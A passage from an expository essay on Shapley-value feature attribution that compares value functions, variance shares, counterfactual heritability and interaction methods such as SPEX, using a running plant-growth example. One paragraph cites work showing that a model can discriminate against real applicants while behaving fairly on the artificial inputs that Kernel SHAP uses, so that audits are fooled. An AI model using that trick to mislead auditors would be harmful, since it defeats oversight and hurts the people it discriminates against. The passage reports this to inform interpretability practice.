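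Lundberg and Lee treated an explanation as a simpler model of the original model, made up of a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. They observed that six existing methods, including the popular LIME and DeepLIFT, produced explanations of this form but assigned different numbers. They proposed three properties for choosing the numbers. Local accuracy means that the numbers add up to the model's output for the case in question. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency is Young's monotonicity condition, applied to a change in the model. They proved that only Shapley values have all three properties.

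For the plant model, 10 + 2g + 4e + 10ge, the explanation is 10 + 7g + 9e if we start from the untreated plant. This is the same formula as for the additive plant. It gives the correct heights for plants with neither factor or both, but predicts 17 and 19 for the plants with only one factor, whose real heights are 12 and 14.

One of Lundberg and Lee's algorithms, Kernel SHAP, finds Shapley values by fitting an additive formula of this kind. It fixes the two ends at 10 and 26 and minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors in between. Here the best fit is off by 5 units for each of the other two plants. With many features, the algorithm tries only a sample of the combinations, since 30 features have about a billion.

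### What the model returns without a feature

A farmer can leave out the fertilizer, but most models can't run with an input missing. To calculate Shapley values for a prediction, we need a value function, a rule that says what the model outputs when only some features count as present. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and defines three common options:

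- A single-baseline value function replaces the absent features with their values in one reference case.
- An interventional value function replaces them with values drawn from reference data, whatever the values of the features that are present, and averages the outputs.
- A conditional value function averages the outputs only over cases that share the values of the features that are present.

Suppose 40% of the plants in a field have both G and fertilizer, 40% have neither, 10% have only G and 10% have only fertilizer. We want to explain why the plant model returns 26 for a plant with both.

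| Value function | Neither present | Only G present | Only fertilizer present | Both present | Share of G | Share of fertilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (untreated plant) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 26 | 7 | 9 |
| Interventional | 17 | 19 | 20 | 26 | 4 | 5 |
| Conditional | 17 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 26 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

Half the plants in this field get fertilizer, so the interventional function gives a plant with G the average of 12 and 26, which is 19. The conditional function uses the fertilizer rate among plants with G, which is 80%, and gives 0.8 × 26 + 0.2 × 12 = 23.2. The shares add up to 16 when we compare the plant with an untreated one and to 9 when we compare it with the average plant.

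If the features are independent, the interventional and conditional functions agree. In the evenly mixed field, both assign 4.75 units to G and 5.75 to fertilizer. Each value is that feature's main effect for the plant (3.5 for G and 4.5 for fertilizer) plus half of the 2.5-unit interaction term.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional function, but because that function is hard to estimate, they often approximate it by assuming that features are independent. Kumar and colleagues point out that Kernel SHAP therefore calculates something close to an interventional version. Other algorithms estimate the conditional version, so two analysts can report different SHAP values for the same prediction without either making an arithmetic mistake. We can't use the uniqueness theorem to decide which analyst to believe, because it applies only after we have chosen a value function.

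Linear models are the simplest case. Suppose a model multiplies each feature x by a coefficient w, adds up the results and adds a constant. If the features are independent, leaving out a feature means replacing it with its mean, whichever other features are present. Adding it back therefore changes the output by the same amount in every order:

φ = w × (x − mean of x)

If a model adds half a point of risk for each year of age and the average age is 50, a 70-year-old's age gets 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. A 50-year-old's age gets none, even though the model adds 25 points for it, because shares are measured from the average prediction. (The shares must be added to that average to give the person's prediction, not to the model's constant, which Lundberg and Lee print as the starting value.) With the interventional function, this formula holds even when the features are correlated.

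### Why defenders prefer it to the alternatives

*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* argues for Shapley values by comparing them with simpler methods. Analysts can add each feature to the baseline separately or remove each from the full set, but in the plant example neither method gives shares that sum to 16. Adding the features in a fixed order does, but then how much of the interaction each feature gets depends on the order chosen. Shapley values also sum to 16, and they avoid this dependence by averaging over all orders equally.

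The simpler rules do worst when causes duplicate each other. Suppose either of two features is enough to raise performance by 1, and having both adds nothing more. Adding each feature alone to the baseline credits them with 2 in total, while removing each in turn from the full set credits them with nothing. The Shapley value gives each a half. It also handles causes that are all necessary. In Rothman's example of the light, where he counted 500% causality, each of the five components would get 20%.

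The paper also tests the methods on a simulated investment strategy with seven features, including a limit on risk. If the analysts add the limit to the benchmark portfolio, it gets no credit for reducing risk, because the benchmark's risk is already low. The limit matters only when other features make the portfolio riskier, and an average over all orders includes those cases.

Defenders also think it is a mistake to leave part of the effect undivided. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an explanation is incomplete or misleading unless it distributes all of the shared interaction effect by a non-arbitrary method. Whether or not that is true of explanations in general, some people need a complete division. A firm that pays performance bonuses, for example, has to decide who gets the part that two teams could only have earned together.

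When a model is additive, every order gives the same answer, so averaging over the orders doesn't change it. Unlike a share of variance, a Shapley value can also apply to a single prediction, which is what someone refused a loan wants to know about. These are good reasons to use Shapley values if we have already decided to give each cause one number and to make the numbers add up. They are much weaker reasons to think that G contributed 7 of the plant's 16 units in the way that a bricklayer contributes some of the bricks in a wall.

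### Uses in 2025 and 2026

SHAP is still one of the main ways to explain a model's predictions. In March 2026, the website Paper Digest ranked Lundberg and Lee's article second among the most influential papers from NeurIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. That ranking is only a rough sign of how widely the method is used, but recent research also shows how far it has spread. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) relies on SHAP's uniqueness theorem in work on video, and *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) considers models that return several outputs. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* uses Shapley values to explain prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true outcome with a given probability.

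Engineers still use the variance version. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) adapted it to the study of system failures when inputs are correlated, and *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) covers estimating the shares when there are many inputs. Bell and colleagues list other uses of Shapley values in allocating insurance risk, identifying key people in social networks and judging how much each training example improves a model.

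Zhou and colleagues, most of them at the technology company Ant Group, use Shapley values to find out why a business metric changed. In their example, an online service has two data centres. The success rate for requests rises from 80% to 90% at one centre and from 50% to 55% at the other, yet the overall rate falls from 71.4% to 66.7%. The overall rate falls because the weaker centre now handles 100 requests instead of 20, while the stronger one still handles 50.

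Their method divides the change among the individual counts at each centre, but two causes are enough to show how it works: the better success rates and the shift in traffic. With the old traffic, the better rates would have raised the overall rate by 8.6 percentage points, and with the new traffic they raise it by 6.7, so their average contribution is a gain of 7.6 points. The same calculation attributes a loss of 12.4 points to the shift in traffic, and the two add up to the actual fall of 4.8.

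## Reporting interactions without dividing them

Zhou and colleagues could have left part of the change at their two data centres undivided. With the old traffic, the better success rates would have raised the overall rate by 8.6 percentage points. With the old success rates, the shift in traffic would have lowered it by 11.4 points. Together, the two changes lowered it by 1.9 points more than adding their separate effects would give. We can report those 1.9 points as a joint effect without dividing them between the two changes.

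For the tallest plant, a list of this kind has 2 units for G, 4 for fertilizer and 10 for the pair. These are the dividends that the Shapley value splits equally, so anyone who reports only the list doesn't have to justify a split. The separate entries still depend on where we start, although the joint entry is 10 either way. If we start from the tallest plant and remove factors, the entries are −12 for G, −14 for fertilizer and +10 for the pair, because removing both makes the plant 16 units shorter rather than 26.

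### Main shares and total shares

The same approach works for variation across a population. In 1948 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding showed how to write any function of independent causes as a sum with one term for each set of causes:

f(W) = Σ f_S(W_S), over every set S of causes

Here W stands for the levels of all the causes and W_S for the levels of those in S. The term for the empty set is the grand mean, and the term for a single cause is its main effect. The term for a pair is the average outcome at the pair's levels minus the grand mean and both main effects. We find the terms for larger sets in the same way. Because the causes are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the outcome.

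Statisticians call this the functional analysis of variance. With two factors, it is the same analysis that attributed 32% of the variance to G, 52% to fertilizer and 16% to their interaction. It also works with continuous inputs and with any number of inputs.

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, review two ways of summarizing the terms, both named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. A cause's main index is the share of the variance that comes from its main effect. Its total index also includes every interaction the cause takes part in. For the evenly mixed field, the Shapley shares lie halfway between the two:

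| | Main share | Shapley share | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 32% | 40% | 48% |
| Fertilizer | 52% | 60% | 68% |
| Sum | 84% | 100% | 116% |

The total shares add up to 116% because both include the 16% for the interaction. Their sum can exceed 100% because they aren't meant to divide the variance into separate parts. A cause's total share is the average variance that remains when we hold all the other causes fixed, as a percentage of the total variance. For G, the variance is 1 among unfertilized plants and 36 among fertilized plants, so the average is 18.5, which is 48% of the total of 38.75. Jensen's explanation of genetic variance, which failed for heritability, does fit G's total share, as long as we average over the environments.

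The total share also works better for Lewontin's crossing lines, where one strain grows taller in the cold and the other in the warmth. If the two temperatures are equally common, genotype's main share is zero, even though switching strains would change every plant's height by 4 units. Genotype's total share is 31%, all from the interaction.

Lewontin's objection still applies, because total shares depend on the population. If the farmer fertilizes 90% of the plants, G's total share rises from 48% to 82%, and fertilizer's falls from 68% to 24%.

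### Attributable fractions above 100%

Epidemiologists' attributable fractions can add up to more than 100% for the same reason. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* presents this as an opportunity to tailor prevention. If a health service can't persuade a patient to stop smoking, it may still prevent heart disease by changing the patient's diet.

Other researchers make the fractions add up to the total. According to *Have We Been Underestimating Modifiable Dementia Risk?*, two earlier studies of dementia calculated a combined fraction for all the risk factors and divided it in proportion to the factors' separate fractions. If we did this for the tallest plant, we would divide its 16 extra units in the ratio of the losses, 12 to 14, giving G 7.4 units and fertilizer 8.6. The Shapley value gives them 7 and 9.

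Attributable fractions can add up to more than the exposures' combined share of cases even when the exposures don't interact. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* describes two hypothetical exposures that nobody has at the same time. One doubles the risk of cancer for 20% of the population, and the other triples it for 30%. A standard formula gives attributable fractions of 17% and 38%, or 54% when added before rounding, but the two exposures together account for only 44% of cases.

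In this example the error comes from the formula, which calculates each fraction as if the other exposure didn't exist. If the risk without either exposure is 100, the average risk in the population is 180. Removing one exposure would lower it by 20, and removing the other would lower it by 60. These are 11% and 33% of 180, which add up to 44%. The dementia paper proposes an additive formula that gives these figures.

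*Disease proportions attributable to environment* points out that even a correct fraction is a poor basis for ranking causes, because it doesn't account for how hard each cause would be to remove.

### Redrawing one cause

Gao and Zhao wanted a measure of explanation that was causal, and they took their idea from studies of twins. They imagine that each individual has a non-identical twin who grows up in exactly the same environment but has a new, independent draw of genes. The more the twins differ, the more the genes explain:

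ξ(G) = Var( Y(G, E) − Y(G′, E) ) / ( 2 × Var(Y) )

Y is the outcome, and G′ is the twin's draw of genes. Gao and Zhao call ξ counterfactual explainability. It equals 1 minus the correlation between the twins, so it is 0 when the twins are always identical and 1 when knowing one doesn't help predict the other.

In the evenly mixed field, half of the redraws leave the plant's genotype unchanged. The others change its height by 2 units if unfertilized and by 12 if fertilized. The average squared change is (0 + 0 + 4 + 144) / 4 = 37. Dividing by twice the variance, 77.5, gives 48%, the same as G's total share. When causes are independent and fully determine the outcome, the redrawing formula always gives the total index.

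To find the interaction's share, Gao and Zhao use the inclusion–exclusion rule from probability:

ξ(G and E) = ξ(G) + ξ(E) − ξ(G or E)

We get the last term by redrawing both causes at once. For the plants it is 100%, so the interaction's share is 48 + 68 − 100 = 16%. This lets Gao and Zhao show the result as two overlapping circles, with the interaction in the overlap.

They describe the part of G's circle outside the overlap as "explained solely by" G, but that part can include effects that also depend on fertilizer. When G and fertilizer work only in combination and 90% of plants have each, the overlap is only 5%, because the main effects already include most of the joint effect.

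Gao and Zhao also prove a uniqueness theorem, so the Shapley value isn't the only measure justified by axioms. Their most important axiom requires the explainability of a group of causes to be an average over the levels of a cause outside the group. This is how we got 18.5 from 1 and 36. Their axioms don't require the shares of individual causes to add up to 100%.

When one cause affects another, Gao and Zhao require a diagram of which causes affect which, and they resample only the part of each cause that the others don't determine. If two videos on a website are identical because one is an unauthorized copy, the original gets all the credit. Likewise, if the farmer fertilizes exactly the plants with G, genotype explains 100% of the variance and fertilizer explains none. This answer follows from Lynch and Bourrat's principle, but their formula doesn't give it. The drawback is that two people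 who draw different diagrams can get different answers from the same data.

Gao and Zhao try the measure on the incomes of American adults in 1994 and 2018, using the logarithm of income. In most age groups, sex, race and education together explain 10% to 15% of the variance. The interaction between sex and education makes up a third to a half of sex's total share, which suggests that education pays off differently for men and women. Race explains little or nothing, but even a large income gap would explain little of the variance if it affected only a small minority. The estimates also aren't very reliable, since two other methods gave considerably different results.

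### A gene with no average effect

Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability: a counterfactual perspective*, bring the idea back to genetics. Suppose a gene makes plants more sensitive to rainfall, so that carriers grow taller than other plants in wet places and shorter in dry ones. If the two effects cancel out, carriers and non-carriers have the same average height, and the standard heritability is zero. But a carrier would usually have grown to a different height without the gene, so Lei and colleagues' measure is positive.

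One of their models works this way:

height = β × gene × rainfall + other causes

The gene is 1 for half the plants and 0 for the rest. Rainfall and the other causes vary independently around zero, each with a variance of 1/4. The standard heritability is zero for any β, while the counterfactual heritability is β² / (4 + 2β²). If β is 2, the counterfactual heritability is one third, all of which comes from the interaction between the gene and rainfall.

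A breeder who wants taller plants may reasonably prefer the standard figure, because spreading the gene wouldn't change the average height. The counterfactual figure is more useful to someone who wants to know whether the gene affects individual plants.

Nobody can observe the twin. Suppose that half the plants with G are 10 units tall and half are 20, and that the same is true of plants without G. Perhaps G does nothing, and the plants on good soil are taller. Or perhaps G adds 10 units on one kind of soil and takes away 10 on another. Lei and colleagues' measure is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second, but if nobody recorded the soil, the data are the same in both cases. A larger sample wouldn't help, because each plant grows only once, with one genotype.

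Researchers can therefore only calculate bounds unless they make further assumptions. In the rainfall model with β equal to 2, Lei and colleagues' formulas put the heritability between 13% and 87% if rainfall is unobserved. Recording rainfall narrows this to between 33% and 67%. A range remains because the gene might still interact with the other, unrecorded causes. Lei and colleagues think the range reflects real uncertainty about nature and nurture, and that any single figure for heritability provides limited information.

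We also have to decide where the twin's genes come from. Drawing them from the same parents makes the twins differ less than drawing them from the whole population. In a simple model with no interaction between genes and environment, drawing from the same parents gives exactly half the heritability that twin studies usually report.

Zhang and Gao (*Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, 2026; first posted December 2025) estimate Gao and Zhao's measure from existing data. To get a single figure, they assume that the causes vary independently and that everything else about a person shifts the outcome by the same amount regardless of the causes' levels. The second assumption rules out the hidden interactions that create the bounds. Ordinary confidence intervals fail when a cause explains nothing, so Zhang and Gao first test for this by shuffling the cause's values among people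 and recalculating the estimate.

They apply the method to a survey in which 1,396 Americans chose between pairs of imaginary immigrants with randomly selected characteristics. Six characteristics, including job plans and education, explain some of the respondents' choices, while gender has no significant share. Every interval for an interaction includes zero. This is only weak evidence that people judge each characteristic separately, because interactions are harder to detect than main effects. The method also assumes that everyone gives a job offer the same weight, which seems doubtful.

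### Too many interactions to list

With two causes, we can leave the interaction undivided by reporting just one more number. With ten features, the report could have 1,023 entries, one for each non-empty set of features, compared with ten Shapley values. Many of the entries may be close to zero, but to be sure we would have to run the model on all 1,024 combinations of present and absent features.

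One way to shorten the list is to include only sets up to a certain size. With ten features, stopping at pairs leaves 55 entries. Interaction indices such as Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor extend the Shapley value to these sets, but their values must still add up to the total, so any larger interactions have to be divided among the smaller sets.

In the plant example with the lamp, the dividends were 10 for G with fertilizer, 8 for G with the lamp, 2 for fertilizer with the lamp, and −6 for all three. If we stop at pairs, the Shapley–Taylor index divides the −6 equally among the three pairs, so they become 8, 6 and 0. The list then shows no interaction between fertilizer and the lamp, although the lamp adds 2 units to a plant with only fertilizer and nothing to an untreated plant.

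Even a shortened list of interactions can be too long for a language model with a long input. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million sets of three. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report that existing interaction indices could handle only about 20 inputs. Their method handles about 1,000 by searching for the few interactions that matter most.

The SPEX paper's running example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", but the positive meaning comes from the combination. SPEX masks different selections of words and records how the model's output changes. It chooses the selections using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. If only a few sets of words have much influence, SPEX can identify them without trying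 every set.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake by GPT-4o mini. They gave the model a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of the word "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". This is a better clue to the mistake than the low scores for "trolley", because it suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

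SPEX's list is a functional analysis of variance in another form. Its population is every possible masking of the text, with each word present half the time. Applying its formula to the plant table gives 15.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 2.5, the same numbers as in the evenly mixed field except for their signs. The entries therefore depend on how the model responds to texts with about half their words missing, which may be unlike the texts it normally processes.

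In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of model runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a large set of words has a strong interaction, its smaller subsets usually have strong effects too. To use this pattern, they train decision trees to imitate the language model and read the interactions from the trees. About 200 entries were enough to describe the trees' predictions for a movie review or a captioned image.

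At least part of the pattern they noticed comes from how they define the entries. For the plant that needs both factors to grow 10 units taller, the list of dividends has a single entry of 10 for the pair. The formula in SPEX and ProxySPEX turns this into three entries of 2.5, one for each factor and one for the pair. Any effect that needs several words at once produces entries for the smaller subsets in the same way, even if those subsets do nothing by themselves.

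Similar difficulties arise in studying the internal parts of language models. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) describe components that suppress a backup. When the main component is removed, the backup takes over, so the main component can look unimportant if tested alone. They therefore measure the effects of sets of components, and average over sets to avoid testing every combination. *PolySAE* (2026) finds pairs of internal features that together have a meaning neither has alone. For example, features for "coffee" and "star" combine in contexts about Starbucks.

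*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses interactions to sort 1,536 features into 73 clusters. Given descriptions of features from one cluster, a language model picked out another member from five candidates 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The clusters capture some of how the features are related, but they are far from a complete explanation.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, and that people are slow to make sense of a list of interactions. Faster computation would not solve the second problem.

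### Giving a group joint credit

Another way to shorten the list is to combine the features that interact. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, use the function

f = X1 + 2·X2·X3

and explain its output when all three features are 1, compared with a baseline where all three are 0. The output rises from 0 to 3, and the Shapley value gives each feature 1. But changing X2 or X3 back to 0 would lower the output by 2, while changing X1 would lower it by only 1. Sivill and Flach therefore give 1 to X1 and 2 to X2 and X3 jointly.

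Their algorithm looks for features that interact, groups them, and gives each group the change in output that the group produces by itself. Because the groups don't interact with each other, these amounts add up to the total change, and they equal the Shapley values we would get by treating each group as one feature. For n features, the number of tests grows in proportion to n log n, which is only slightly faster than n.

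When an effect occurs only if every cause is present, it is natural to attribute it to the causes as a group. Owen (2022), in *Variable importance and explainable AI*, mentions the 1977 collision of two airliners at Tenerife, which might not have happened without the fog, the crowded airport, the extra fuel, the distractions or the communication problems. He asks which of these was "most causal". If all of them were necessary, we can attribute the accident to the whole set without dividing it among them.

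Groups are less helpful when each cause also has some effect by itself. In the plant table, Shapley Sets would give all 16 units to G and fertilizer jointly, so we wouldn't learn that G alone adds 2 units and fertilizer alone adds 4. Groups can also grow through chains of interactions. If one feature interacts with a second, and the second with a third, all three end up in one group even if the first and third don't interact. Sivill and Flach ignore interactions below a chosen threshold, which keeps the groups smaller but makes them depend on the threshold. In a language model, where a word's effect often depends on the words around it, a low threshold could easily put the whole text into one group, and the explanation would then only attribute the whole output to the whole text.

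## Whether the objections apply to a trained model

Some of Lewontin and Sober's objections depend on facts about organisms that aren't true of a trained model. For example, nobody can raise the same child in two homes, whereas anyone who can run a credit model can score the same applicant with and without a steady job. Other objections depend only on the arithmetic of interaction, and these apply to any function that isn't additive. Kumar and colleagues criticize Shapley values on several grounds, and Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual explainability of black-box prediction models*, borrow an idea from twin studies, but neither paper checks one by one whether the older premises hold for a model. Doing so extends Lewontin and Sober's arguments to a case that neither of them discussed.

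### Querying a model

The practical obstacle that Lewontin saw to measuring human norms of reaction does not arise for a trained model. If a model has two yes-or-no features, four queries give us its entire norm of reaction. We can also change one input and run the model again to observe the twin that Lei and colleagues could only imagine. They could give only bounds because some causes, such as soil, were unrecorded, but an ordinary model's output depends only on its inputs.

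This method shows how the model behaves, which may not be how plants grow. Suppose we trained a model on the field where the farmer fertilized all the plants with G and no others, so that every plant was either 10 or 26 units tall. The formulas 10 + 16g, 10 + 16e and 10 + 16ge all fit that field perfectly. For a plant with G but no fertilizer, they give heights of 26, 10 and 10, and for a plant with fertilizer but no G, they give 10, 26 and 10. Each formula provides a complete norm of reaction, but the field contained neither kind of plant, so these predictions depend on which formula the training happened to produce.

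Kumar and colleagues describe the same problem for a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. Changing one feature while keeping the others fixed gives the model an input that can't exist. They cite Slack and colleagues, who showed that someone could exploit this to hide discrimination. A model can discriminate illegally against real applicants but behave differently on the artificial combinations that Kernel SHAP uses, so its explanations look fair.

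Knowing the whole norm of reaction also doesn't tell us how to divide an output, as the plant table shows. Lewontin called it conceptually impossible to assign separate amounts to interacting causes, so better access to the data can't answer his objection. This part of the objection doesn't apply to additive models. For models that aren't additive, Kumar and colleagues find the Shapley value "conceptually limited" even when the features are independent and we don't have to choose between value functions.

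### The population returns as background data

A SHAP explanation usually compares a prediction with the average prediction over a set of background data. This set plays the same role as the population in an analysis of variance. If half the plants in the background data have G, independently of fertilizer, the interventional value function gives the following shares for the tallest plant.

| | Half the plants fertilized | 90% fertilized |
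|---|---|---|
| Average height | 15.5 | 19.1 |
| Share of G | 4.75 | 5.75 |
| Share of fertilizer | 5.75 | 1.15 |
| Height above average | 10.5 | 6.9 |

In the 90% column, knowing only that a plant has G raises its expected height to 0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 12 = 24.6, and knowing only that it has fertilizer raises it to 20. G therefore adds 5.5 units if we reveal it first and 6 if we reveal it second, for an average of 5.75. Fertilizer adds 0.9 if we reveal it first and 1.4 if we reveal it second, for an average of 1.15.

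The model and the plant are the same in both columns, but the ranking reverses, as it did for the shares of variance. So an explanation of a single prediction can depend on the population as much as a heritability does. Sober's argument about Jane also applies. If a definite number of units in the model's output came from fertilizer, adding more fertilized plants to the background data couldn't change that number.

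Additivity removes only part of this dependence. In the additive model, 10 + 7g + 9e, G's share is 3.5 and E's is 4.5 when half the plants get fertilizer. When 90% do, E's share falls to 0.9, so the ranking reverses here as well. G's share stays at 3.5 because it depends only on how common G is. When the causes interact, the same change in fertilizer use raises G's share from 4.75 to 5.75, although G is just as common as before.

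The main reason a person is refused credit can also depend on which applicants they are compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulate an applicant who recently fell seriously behind on payments and is using 53% of their available revolving credit. Missed payments account for the largest part of the score gap between this applicant and a broad sample of applicants who only just passed. Revolving credit use accounts for the largest part when the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar payment histories and use 27% of their revolving credit on average. Regulation B, the US rule on explaining credit refusals, doesn't settle which comparison to use. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, its official interpretations describe comparing the applicant either with people at or slightly above the passing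 score or with all applicants.

### Is this relativity or error?

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* replies that changing the baseline changes the question, so a change in the answer is "the correct behaviour". It counts dependence on the baseline as a failure only if the researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as canonical. The paper acknowledges that the effect can be large. It cites work showing that changing the baseline from zero to the mean can reverse the sign of most features' scores under integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the case.

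The reply is right that 1.15 isn't a bad estimate of 5.75. But Lewontin objected to people using a heritability of 32% to predict what would happen outside the field where it was measured, and he didn't say it was false within that field. Anyone who makes the reply already accepts his objection. The reply also resembles Northcott's defence of comparisons with a named alternative, but Northcott's number gives the farmer the effect of a particular change. Removing the fertilizer would make the tallest plant 14 units shorter in either field, whereas no single change to that plant would make it 1.15 units shorter.

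Stating the baseline is still much better than leaving it out. Researchers can't avoid the problem of choosing one by agreeing on a default. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution.

Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, go further and treat some dependence on the population as desirable. They point out that "Why is growth 2%?" needs one answer if we expected 5% and another if we are comparing the country with a shrinking economy. They also want unusual causes to get more credit than normal ones. Oxygen and lightning may both be necessary for a forest fire, but we mention the lightning because the oxygen is always there.

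By this standard, fertilizer's share should fall when most plants have it, because it then does little to explain why one plant is taller than the rest. This is a good reason to let the population affect which cause we mention. But the share still doesn't measure how much the fertilizer did for the plant, since withholding the fertilizer would have the same result in both fields.

### The value function and the list of features

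The shares depend on the value function as well as the background data, so stating the background data alone doesn't determine them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls a Shapley value reported without its value function an "underdetermined quantity".

The choice matters most when features are correlated. In the earlier example of the field, half the plants have G, and only those plants get fertilizer. If the model is 10 + 16g, the tallest plant is 8 units above the average of 18. The interventional function gives all 8 units to G, because changing the fertilizer input does not change the prediction. The conditional function gives 4 to G and 4 to fertilizer, because in this field knowing whether a plant got fertilizer tells you its genotype.

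The better answer depends on why we are asking. An engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses should prefer 8 and 0. A regulator may want to know whether a lender's model treats people of different races differently through a stand-in such as neighbourhood, even if the model doesn't use race itself. The conditional function can detect this. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because the conditional function requires a model of how all the features are related, while the interventional one relies on cases unlike those the model was trained on.

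Kumar and colleagues also show that listing a feature twice changes the conditional shares. Suppose the data for the evenly mixed field have one column for whether the farmer bought fertilizer for a plant and another for whether the farmer spread it, and the two columns always match.

| | One fertilizer column | Two matching columns |
|---|---|---|
| G | 4.75 | 5.17 |
| Fertilizer bought | – | 2.67 |
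| Fertilizer spread | 5.75 | 2.67 |

G adds 3.5 units if it comes before any information about fertilizer and 6 if it comes after. G comes first in half the orders when there is one fertilizer column but in only a third when there are two, so its average rises. The two fertilizer columns together get 5.33, less than the single column did, and because they split that amount, G ranks first in the list.

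Kumar and colleagues point out that if one of the matching features is a protected characteristic and the other isn't, two auditors could therefore get different results from what is effectively the same model by listing different features. One proposed remedy, which requires knowing which feature causes the other, restricts the orders so that causes come before their effects. A feature that is only a consequence of the other then gets no share, and adding it to the list doesn't change the remaining shares.

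Sudjianto and Burakov avoid some of the problem by grouping features. They treat a credit card's balance, its limit and the percentage of the limit in use as one block, since any one of these follows from the other two. This is sensible for credit cards, but most features overlap without determining each other exactly, which makes it less clear which ones belong in the same block.

### Two descriptions of one model

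Gao and Zhao give an example in which even the presence of interaction depends on how we describe the inputs. A version of it uses two fair coins and a model that returns +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Suppose the model's inputs are the result of the first coin and whether the coins match. The output then depends only on the second input, so the first coin gets no credit. If the inputs are instead the results of the two coins, neither coin helps to predict the output by itself, and the whole effect is an interaction. When the coins match, the output is 1 unit above its average of zero, and the Shapley value gives each coin half of that unit.

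Both descriptions contain the same information, and the two inputs are statistically independent in each. Yet the model is additive in one and consists entirely of interaction in the other. We have to choose a model's variables before we can say whether it is additive, and so whether Lewontin would allow us to divide its output.

Gao and Zhao's solution is to ask how the inputs came about. If someone tossed both coins and then compared them, the match is a consequence of the coins, and the first coin partly explains the output. If someone tossed the first coin and then used a separate random draw to decide whether to make the second coin match it, the match is itself a cause. This works for coins, but a model's inputs often include quantities that an engineer calculated for convenience. A lender's model might depend only on the percentage of a credit limit in use. If we list the limit and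 that percentage as features, the interventional function gives the limit zero attribution. If we list the limit and the balance instead, the limit gets some attribution, although no applicant's score changes.

### What causal versions settle

Some of these disagreements arise because people want an explanation of the world and get an explanation of the model's predictions. In Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a patient ignores the doctor's instructions and eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. Both breakfast and diabetes raise glucose:

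glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is coded as 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for everyone else. A good model uses breakfast to interpret the test. Martin and Haufe's approximate formula gives a patient with a reading of 135 who ate 60 units of carbohydrate about a 69% chance of having diabetes. With the same reading after 90 units, the chance is about 2%, because the breakfast is enough to explain the high glucose. The conditional Shapley values for the second patient are roughly +4 percentage points for glucose and −18 for breakfast.

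Among patients with the same glucose reading, those who ate a bigger breakfast are less likely to have diabetes, but this does not mean that a big breakfast protects against diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes both affect glucose, which makes glucose a collider. The two causes of a collider become associated when we look only at cases where it has a given value.

To avoid this, Martin and Haufe ask how informative breakfast would be if we had set the glucose level ourselves. Breakfast would then carry no information about diabetes, so its share is zero, while glucose keeps its 4 points. This matches what we know about breakfast, but the shares now add up to +4 points even though the patient's risk is 13 points below average. The cc-Shapley method removes a misleading number by giving up efficiency, which was one of the main reasons to use Shapley values.

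The original −18 describes the model correctly, because the model does return a lower risk for a patient who ate more. It is wrong only as a claim about what causes diabetes. Martin and Haufe show that colliders can also give a high body mass index a negative score in a simulated diabetes model. A doctor who knows about diabetes would notice the mistake, but a researcher using the model to discover unknown risk factors might not.

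Do-Shapley values take a different approach. As Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, explain, the value of a set of features is the expected outcome if we intervened to set those features to their actual values:

v(S) = E[Y | do(S = s)]

In the example, age, education and seniority affect salary. The interventional function leaves out education's effect on seniority. The conditional function includes this effect, but it also uses education to update the estimate of the person's age, as if education affected age. The do-Shapley function includes education's effect on seniority and leaves age unchanged.

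To calculate these values, we need to know which variables affect which, and the data must be sufficient to work out the effect of every intervention. There could be as many interventions as there are sets of features. Parafita and colleagues make the method more practical by training one causal model to estimate all these effects, so researchers don't have to derive a separate formula for each.

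Even a correct causal diagram doesn't determine the shares. Suppose a model predicts salary from seniority, at $1,000 per grade, and an employee is 5 grades above average. Training leads to promotion, and this employee's training would lead us to expect 4 of those 5 grades. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, compares several rules for such chains of causes. Applied to this employee, they give three different answers:

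| Rule | Training | Seniority |
|---|---|---|
| Credit only the direct cause | $0 | $5,000 |
| Average over both orders | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Always put training first | $4,000 | $1,000 |

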